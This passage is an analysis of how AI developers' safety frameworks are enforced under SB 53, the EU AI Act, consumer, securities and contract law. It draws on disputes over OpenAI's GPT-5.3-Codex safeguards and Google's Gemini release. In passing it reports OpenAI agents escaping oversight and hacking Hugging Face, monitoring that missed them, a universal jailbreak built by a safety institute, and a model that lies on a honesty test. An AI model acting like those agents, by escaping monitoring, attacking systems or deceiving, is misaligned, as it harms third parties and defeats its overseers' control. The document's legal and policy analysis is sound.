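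| Law | What the developer did wrong | Can officials order the model offline? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Broke its framework and lied about it | No | $2 million |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably the same | Probably not | About $2 million |
| EU AI Act | May have failed in its statutory duty to test and reduce risks | Yes | €600 million |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Broke its framework | Only if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | $60 million for 60 days, for the skipped test alone |

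If the developer had deleted the test from its framework and published the change before the release, it would have broken no promise under SB 53. It would have had to justify the deletion publicly, and a rival's imminent launch would have been an embarrassing reason to give. In Europe the change would have helped much less, because the developer would still have had to show that it had tested the model adequately.

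### Do these laws reward vagueness?

If the developer had promised only to "assess cyber risks as appropriate", California's attorney general would have had a weak case over the missing test. Vague wording helps companies avoid penalties, so their lawyers have a good reason to remove details from a framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog that accused OpenAI, told Fortune that for companies under SB 53, "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

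Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the document they publish to comply with the law. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53, while calling its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California could argue that the older policies also count, since the law's definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But a company that writes a document for the law presumably hopes regulators will consider only that document.

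SB 53 is not the only reason published commitments are vague. Researchers who graded twelve frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect, already found the commitments too vague to predict what companies would do. Anthropic turned some of its strictest rules into recommendations in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, but it gave reasons other than the law and already had a separate compliance document.

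SB 53 limits vagueness a little. A framework must cover all ten topics to comply, and even a developer that has promised very little can't falsely claim to have run a test. But a company that addresses every topic in general terms and describes its conduct honestly faces little risk of enforcement by the attorney general.

The objection is much weaker against the EU's rules, because a provider that promises less still has to comply with the AI Act. The Code also calls for more specific frameworks than SB 53 does, and the AI Office sees them unredacted.

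A legislature can let companies write their own rules and still set a minimum standard for them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. New York could move sooner if its new office uses its rulemaking power in 2027 to make companies list in their frameworks each test, when they will run it and what result would stop a release.

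## How is the wording of a commitment read, and who decides?

When a law requires a developer to follow its own framework, someone has to decide what the framework means. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that checked the Seoul signatories' frameworks, publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own rules, and so violating SB 53, in February 2026 and again in September. OpenAI denied it both times, and most of the dispute is about how to read a few phrases.

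### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risks of such a model in one column and the safeguards in the next. The safeguards column includes an instruction to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal use. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their monitoring.

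That entry sets no further condition. But the risk column describes models getting around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". This capability is the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction.

The Midas Project said that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" in *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report released with the model, and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the model had not shown such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

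The requirement makes more sense if it covers every model with High cyber capability and OpenAI can satisfy it by proving that the model lacks autonomy. An appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one is to show through testing that the model can't act autonomously. There would be little point in listing this if a lack of autonomy already exempted the model, as OpenAI's reading implies. OpenAI's reading does have some support, because the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and the only risk in the relevant row that comes from the model itself, rather than its users, involves autonomy.

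On that view, the two sides differ mainly over what OpenAI must do when it can't tell how autonomous a model is. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside lab's test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But CAISI saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its own results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

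Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, and argues that it should have treated autonomy the same way. The objection is strong because it holds even if OpenAI is right about the wording. OpenAI also could not easily claim to have met the standard, since it conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviews the model's actions afterwards, was not adequate for this.

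Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside commentator, wrote about the passage in April 2025, long before there was a dispute over it. He said in his post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. His remark fits Midas's reading a little better, though he was not discussing what should happen to a model without autonomy.

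The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly said which reading it accepts.

### Astra and the missing risk tiers

The September allegation concerns a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its SB 53 compliance document from May. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each has risk tiers, mostly numbered from 1 to 3. Forlini reported that OpenAI had published no tier for any of its major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. Forlini also reported that Midas alleged at least three violations of SB 53 this year.

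Under its framework, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model. It never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model. This is looser than the commitment Forlini describes in her article, which is to give each new model a tier in every category.

For cyberattacks, the missing tier makes little practical difference, because the definition of Tier 3 matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and OpenAI had already announced that Astra met that threshold.

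Midas has a better case on loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. OpenAI writes in the newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it also publishes details of its assessments at launch, Astra's documents should include something about loss of control. OpenAI could point to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the model's behavior, but it is debatable whether such tests amount to an estimate of severity and probability. OpenAI also called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", which is a good reason to label a result as tentative rather than publish nothing.

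OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and frameworks. California has not announced any action over this allegation either. The attorney general might not need to decide what OpenAI promised, because SB 53 itself requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments at release.

### Was Gemini 2.5 Pro released in March 2025?

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025, without publishing any safety testing information, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card, a document that usually includes safety results, because the company considered the release "experimental".

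Critics said Google had broken both its 2023 pledge to the White House and its Seoul commitments (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). Google then published a six-page model card. The company called the charge "inaccurate" and said a more detailed report would follow once it made the final version fully available (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

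The 2023 pledge calls for a report on each significant public release, and the Seoul text calls for public transparency about how companies carry out their commitments. Google could argue that an experimental version was not yet a release, or that publishing a report late still fulfills the pledge.

Calling a model "experimental" is a weak defence for releasing it without a safety report, because people who use a free experimental model face the same risks as users of a finished one, and the report is supposed to inform them. Hersey described civil society groups' worry that Google was failing to meet its commitments through "a novel way to release new models".

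Google has a better defence on timing, because neither pledge sets a deadline for a model's report. The lawmakers seem to have noticed this, since their letter asked Google to set a specific timeline for future reports. A critic can still argue from the purpose of the pledges, rather than their wording, that a report should arrive when people start using the model, since that is when they need it.

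Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. This didn't answer the complaint, which was about publishing results. No official body ruled on the matter.

### Where the wording leaves room

Many disputes are about the trigger, the condition that brings a commitment into effect. After two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several experts said they had apparently crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

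A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a plain reading covered the attack, but he admitted it was unclear whether the flaws were severe enough. A model can also meet the threshold by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The second route seems closer to what happened, though "novel" and "hardened" are also open to argument. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It later implied that the threshold had not been met when it called Astra, a model it says was not involved in the attack, its first Critical model.

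A numerical threshold helps, but companies can still dispute what it covers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on The Midas Project's tracking, describes an xAI rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

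Gallagher also describes a dispute over Google's promise to evaluate updates that bring "a material increase in performance". An updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its evaluations of the older model covered the update, then said it had done additional ones.

The verb in a commitment also matters. A developer that writes "will" makes a promise, one that writes "may" keeps an option open, and one that writes "aim to" promises only an effort. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, which was a forecast rather than a promise. The forecast was wrong, as OpenAI was still rewriting the document in August 2026 when it disclosed that Astra may have reached that level, according to Axios.

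OpenAI's promise to halt development is firmer, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, which could mean writing them down rather than putting them in place. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards during the development of Critical models, so the better reading is that it must both specify the safeguards and put them in place. The pause OpenAI announced in August lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

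Developers also reserve the right to revise their frameworks, and the GPT-5.3-Codex case suggests they can sometimes get the same result without revising them. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said what it had meant by the rule and that it would clarify the wording in a later version. Midas objected that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Even if OpenAI was sincere, readers first learned of the condition when the company needed to rely on it.

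### Rules a court might use

Courts have long-standing rules for interpreting ambiguous wording, most of them developed for contracts. It is unclear how far these rules apply to a safety framework, because a company writes it alone and nobody signs it.

| Rule | In a contract | In a policy a company publishes on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Take the words as a reasonable reader would | Applies, from the position of the other party | Applies in consumer law; probably applies under SB 53 |
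| Read the document as a whole, and prefer specific terms to general ones | Applies | Probably applies, since it is a rule about how people use language |
| Read doubtful words against their author | Applies if other rules don't settle the matter, mainly when one side wrote the terms | Doubtful, since the rule protects the other party to an agreement |
| Look at how the parties have behaved under the agreement | Applies | Weak, since the public hasn't agreed to anything |

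The reasonable-reader rule weakens OpenAI's position in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Under that rule, a commitment means what readers could gather from the published text, so an intention that OpenAI disclosed ten months later counts for little. If the document is read as a whole, the risk column supports OpenAI's case but the appendix weakens it. Giving specific terms priority over general ones somewhat favours Midas, because the instruction in the safeguards column is the most specific statement of what OpenAI must do.

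The rule that unclear wording is read against its author would favour Midas most clearly, but it is the least likely to apply. American consumer law has a similar rule. Regulators judge an advertisement by how reasonable consumers would understand it, and if it has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller can be liable for the false one. By contrast, the International Court of Justice reads states' promises narrowly, which favours the state that made them.

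OpenAI could also argue that the state shouldn't penalise anyone without fair notice of what the law requires. Courts take this argument seriously when a government wrote the unclear rule, but it is less persuasive from a company that wrote the rule itself and could have clarified it at any time. SB 53's good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI from penalties for claiming that it had complied, but not for failing to put required safeguards in place.

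American courts sometimes accept a government agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule. They do this because they assume the legislature wanted the agency to settle such questions, and they are wary of explanations that an agency produces only to defend itself. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, but nothing in it suggests that a developer's interpretation of its framework is final.

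The rule that unclear wording is read against its author is weaker still for the White House and Seoul pledges, since Google did not write either text alone. Contract rules would apply in full to a purchase agreement with the Pentagon, and to a testing agreement if it is legally binding. If both sides negotiated the wording, reading it against one of them would make little sense. European courts would consider the AI Act's purpose and context as well as its wording, which makes an argument based on a label like "experimental" harder to win.

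### Who gets to decide?

The company that made a commitment is the first to interpret it, and before a release it is usually the only one. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it, although the board can reverse those decisions.

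A company knows its model and what it meant by its rules, but it also wants to sell the model. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, as saying the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. OpenAI's treatment of Astra also shows that a company can interpret a rule against its own commercial interest.

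Outside evaluators have no model to sell, and they can publish their reading of a commitment within days. But they work mostly from public documents, so The Midas Project couldn't tell whether OpenAI had safeguards that OpenAI hadn't described. Watchdogs also get more attention for finding a breach than for finding compliance. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. That approach would leave fewer vague rules, though someone would still have to apply them.

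A regulator like the EU's AI Office can demand records, so it avoids the evaluators' main weakness. It could also publish its reading of an unclear phrase without penalising anyone, which would help every developer with similar wording. California's silence since February has left them unsure how it will be read. But a regulator is a poor judge of a dispute it started by making a request, and a company that disagrees can go to court.

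A court's reading binds both sides, but it usually comes too late to affect the release in dispute, so it would be more useful for later models. A contested lawsuit can take years, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 five months after GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra two months after that.

### A commitment that outsiders could check

OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to have outsiders test a model's safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and if high-quality testing is available. OpenAI decides whether both conditions are met, and it doesn't say how long the tests should last or what happens if the safeguards fail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Quantitative thresholds would also make OpenAI's commitment clearer.

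A stricter version might read as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. This commitment covers every model that solves at least 70% of the simulated network attacks in OpenAI's cyber range, and any frontier model that OpenAI hasn't tested there.
2. "Release" means giving access to anyone outside OpenAI except safety testers, even if OpenAI calls the model experimental or a preview.
3. At least 21 days before release, OpenAI will give the model, with its launch safeguards, to a tester from a published list. The tester will spend at least 100 hours trying to get past them.
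4. If one method gets forbidden help on at least half of 50 agreed requests, within 200 tries each, OpenAI will not release the model until the tester confirms that the method succeeds on fewer than three.
5. On the day of release, the tester will publish the dates, hours and results. It may leave out the details of a working attack.
6. The tester decides whether OpenAI has met these terms. OpenAI may weaken them only with 60 days' public notice, and not for a model already in testing.

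GPT-5.3-Codex would have come under this rule, because it solved 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range. It would also have failed the test, because Britain's AISI built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours that worked on roughly 78% of the requests OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries at each.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It judged the remaining risk low enough, partly because its monitoring could still catch people who got past the other safeguards. If that was right, a limit of half the requests would have been too strict, and OpenAI could reasonably have chosen a higher one. If OpenAI had published a limit, outsiders could have used the tester's report to check whether the company had kept to it.

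## Who can sue over a broken safety promise under general law?

Someone who can prove that a developer broke a published promise still needs a legal right to sue. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act leave enforcement of safety frameworks to officials, but older, more general laws let more people sue. Customers and officials can use consumer protection law, investors can use securities law, and a person who received a promise can sometimes use contract law. State attorneys general can also negotiate promises from a company that needs their approval, and go to court if it breaks them.

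### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A seller deceives consumers if it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to mislead anyone.

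Companies often reply that the statement was puffery, meaning it was too vague or aspirational for a court to treat as factual. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, but "we roast our beans every morning" is not, because someone could check it.

Since the late 1990s the FTC has used the deception test to hold companies to their own privacy policies, including many that no law required. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for messages about Prozac. The FTC charged that Lilly had promised confidentiality without the training and checks needed to provide it. In 2004 the FTC pursued Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to data it already held.

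The second case probably applies less to developers that rewrite their safety frameworks, because Gateway's customers had already handed over their data, while a customer who dislikes a developer's new framework can usually cancel.

Only the FTC can sue under its statute, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It gets an order instead and can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

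States have similar laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation. Most also let customers sue, though customers generally have to show a loss.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, nine of which also name the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's test for deception is almost the same as the FTC's. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely presented a dedication to safety as a core part of its mission and falsely claimed that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

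Florida's main evidence about testing involves GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The state says OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release, tested the model for one week instead of months, and went ahead after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove this, OpenAI will have trouble showing that its testing was adequate, though what counts as "adequate" is very much open to dispute.

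Florida also cites the Preparedness Framework, which it says required experts and outside auditors to extensively evaluate high-risk systems. This part of the case looks weaker because OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall.

The most exact promise in the complaint concerns computing power. In 2023 OpenAI said a new team working on controlling AI much smarter than people would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%. A court could check those figures, so OpenAI could hardly call the promise puffery. But few people probably chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power, so Florida might struggle to show that the promise was material to consumers.

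Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states filed separately but coordinated their suits, which share the same counsel and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

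Most of the states' examples concern harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. But Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety testing and of creating agents that hacked other companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up the safety testing.

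OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. On rogue agents, it said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's response is a reasonable start on the charges about children, especially if most of the incidents happened before it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its testing.

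California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case concerns the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, and that it then ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped.

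That is probably the best AI example of a deception claim over a safety statement. "Constant oversight" describes what a company is doing, and its records should show whether anyone was watching. But a court could easily treat a statement that safety is core to the company's mission as puffery.

California cites its unfair competition and nuisance laws on the first page, rather than SB 53. One advantage of these laws is that they let the state ask for an injunction.

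No court has publicly decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone in these cases. Florida's case has moved furthest. A federal judge sent it back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a technology policy tracker, lists the motion as under deliberation.

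Some of the eight states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state that won such an order would gain control over what OpenAI may build through a complaint about advertising. Judges may well hesitate to go that far, since a court can fix a misleading statement by ordering the company to correct it.

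Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum penalty could reach $10 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A court might count far fewer violations or set a much lower penalty for each. But the states know this kind of suit can work, because Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children.

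### Securities law

Investors can sue if a company misled them about something that mattered to the value of its shares. Under the main US anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, they must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact;
- it did so knowingly or recklessly;
- they relied on the statement when they bought or sold, which courts can presume if the shares trade in an efficient market;
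- they lost money because of it, typically when the truth came out and the price fell.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, can also sue, and it doesn't have to show that any investor lost money.

Companies have won two well-known cases by arguing that their ethics codes were puffery. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its standards of conduct, and the share price fell. A union pension fund argued that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting those standards. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), calling such a code "inherently aspirational" because it sets out how staff should behave and is not a claim that they always do.

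The court also doubted that investors would care that Hewlett-Packard had published ethical standards, since SEC rules required it to. An AI developer could try the same argument about a framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. But the comparison isn't perfect, because SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks.

The health insurer in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Regulators then found serious failures and temporarily barred it from enrolling new members in some Medicare plans. Another federal appeals court dismissed the investors' case, calling the statements generic and a textbook example of puffery.

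The court that decided Cigna's case had earlier allowed a suit over more concrete statements. JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, described its pollution equipment in its share prospectus and said that teams monitored it 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the court held that a company can mislead investors by describing its precautions in such detail without disclosing that they aren't working.

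OpenAI's "We build for safety at every step" resembles the language in the Hewlett-Packard and Cigna cases. A developer's claim that a team monitors its agents around the clock is closer to the statements in JinkoSolar. If the team exists but keeps missing escapes, the developer may have to disclose those failures.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. They need a statement that the omission made misleading. A listed developer that never discusses its outside testing therefore faces less risk under this rule than one that describes only part of it.

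### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. The anti-fraud rule already covered its private share sales, but the listing gave many more investors a reason to study its safety statements and made the company subject to a stricter law.

Before listing, a company files a registration statement, including the prospectus for investors, with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under that statement can sue if it contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

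Listed companies also have some statutory protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection, but courts still consider whether the prospectus contained specific warnings.

In the amended registration statement it filed on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

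A court would treat the two parts of Anthropic's statement differently. The expectation is an opinion about the future. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it turns out wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The remark about current models is closer to a statement of fact. If Anthropic's internal records showed that its current models had already met the threshold, investors could argue that the company had described a past event as a mere expectation.

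Admitting that it had met the threshold also protects Anthropic, because investors who knew this before they bought shares will find it harder to complain later that the company hid how fast its models were improving. Its warning at launch that some jailbreaks would probably get through would have given similar protection if Anthropic had been a listed company when the White House forced Fable 5 offline in June. Its share price might well have fallen, but shareholders would have needed to find a misleading statement elsewhere to sue over.

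Investors may have little to recover for now. Section 11 damages depend mainly on how far the shares have fallen below their offering price. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing but stood about 45% above it by December 4, Fortune reported. At that price, an investor who bought in the offering and still held the shares would have no loss to recover, even if the registration statement contained a serious falsehood.

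Securities law gives no rights to people harmed by a model unless they also own shares, and it doesn't let officials demand a fix. But the threat of a shareholder suit could push executives to improve their safeguards, or just to describe them more vaguely.

### Contract and promissory estoppel

A contract usually needs an offer, acceptance and something given in exchange, so a developer that publishes a framework on its website has made no bargain with the people who read it. A business customer could ask the developer to write the framework's promises into its contract and, if the developer agreed, could sue for breach if those promises were broken. Most ordinary users accept the developer's standard terms, which typically disclaim guarantees and limit how users can sue.

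Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises that were not part of a bargain. In California, the person suing must show a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and a resulting injury. Reliance means that the person did something, or held back, because of the promise, so this legal duty is narrower than the moral duties that promises can create. The court may order less than full performance, such as compensation for wasted spending.

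*Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) shows how specific the promise has to be. Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted with nude photographs of her. She got no help for months. Then a Yahoo executive called and said she would personally take the matter to the responsible team, and that they would deal with it. The profiles stayed up for about two more months. A federal appeals court let Barnes pursue a claim based on that call, but said that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough.

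A safety framework looks much more like Yahoo's general policy than like its executive's call. But if a developer's chief executive told an official by phone that the company would fix a flaw by Monday, that would be closer to the promise in *Barnes*. The government could try to show that it held back an order because of the promise, but it would rarely do so, since it could usually issue the order instead.

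The best-known AI case about an abandoned founding promise is *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. In his first suit, in February 2024, he claimed breach of contract and promissory estoppel, relying on what he called a founding agreement, pieced together from emails and OpenAI's founding documents. He withdrew that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August.

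By the time the second case reached a jury in 2026, the remaining claims were breach of charitable trust (misusing assets held for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at another person's expense).

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they therefore never decided whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

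*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, describes the verdict as one about timing rather than purpose, and so not as evidence that OpenAI kept its founding promises or that such promises can't bind a company. The verdict does show that people who want to enforce an old promise have to act quickly. The limit in Musk's case was three years. When a company moves away from a promise in stages, as OpenAI did over several years, it is hard to know which stage starts that period. A person who sues at the first hint of change may not yet be able to show a breach, but waiting for proof risks missing the deadline.

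Unlike most people, Musk could also point to his donations as evidence of reliance. A member of the public who felt reassured by OpenAI's mission but did nothing in response would have no claim under promissory estoppel.

### Undertakings that attorneys general negotiated

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had unusual power over OpenAI because its original nonprofit was a charity, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Both supervise how charities use their assets. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and either attorney general could have gone to court to stop it.

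They negotiated instead. When OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). That phrase is as vague as many of the companies' own, but the terms that the two states obtained were more exact:

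- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.
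- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

The second term is stricter than the usual balancing duty for directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation. On paper, it bars OpenAI's directors from citing lost profits as a reason to reject a safety measure.

The third comes closest to covering a government request. Officials who want OpenAI to hold back a model could take their evidence to the committee, which can agree but doesn't have to. The terms don't give officials a right to insist.

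The legal test is whether OpenAI kept its commitments. California recorded its terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, while Delaware issued a statement that it did not object to the restructuring on the agreed terms. If OpenAI dissolved the committee or ignored its order to halt a release, either attorney general could use those commitments and the state's power over charities to ask a court to make the company comply. A court order would be more useful than a fine because it could keep the model off the market.

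Other people generally can't enforce these terms. Even an attorney general might struggle to prove that directors privately thought about profits when they approved a release, since the directors could record that they had considered the mission. Attorneys general also have less leverage now than they did before the restructuring.

California sued both the foundation and the company a year later. On the first page of its complaint, it cited laws that apply to any business, whether or not that business has negotiated anything with the state.

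### One sentence under each kind of law

Suppose a developer posts on its website, "We will not release a model until outside experts have tested it." In March it repeats the sentence in the prospectus for an offering of shares at $50 each. In April it signs up a hospital, which spends $300,000 on connecting the developer's models to its systems. In June the developer releases a new model that no outsider has tested. A newspaper reveals this in August, and the shares fall to $40.

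| Route | Who could sue | What they could get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The FTC, a state attorney general and, in many states, customers who lost money | An order to stop misleading people; in many states, penalties | Showing that customers cared about outside testing |
| Securities law | Investors; the SEC | Up to $10 a share for someone who bought in the offering and sold at $40 | Showing that the sentence was misleading in March |
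| Contract or promissory estoppel | The hospital | Compensation for its loss | Showing that the developer made the promise to the hospital, or that the hospital relied on it |
| Negotiated undertaking | The attorney general who obtained it | An order to withhold the model until experts have tested it | There may be no such undertaking |

The investors have a problem because a promise that was later broken wasn't necessarily false when it was made. The developer may have intended in March to test every model. The investors would have a much better case if the developer had already decided to skip the test, or had released untested models before the offering. Even then, the developer could reduce the damages by proving that something else, such as bad sales figures, caused part of the fall in price.

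Timing is less of an obstacle for a consumer protection agency. If the sentence was still on the website in July, the developer was telling new customers that it followed a practice it had abandoned. An agency could argue that this was misleading regardless of what the developer had intended in March.

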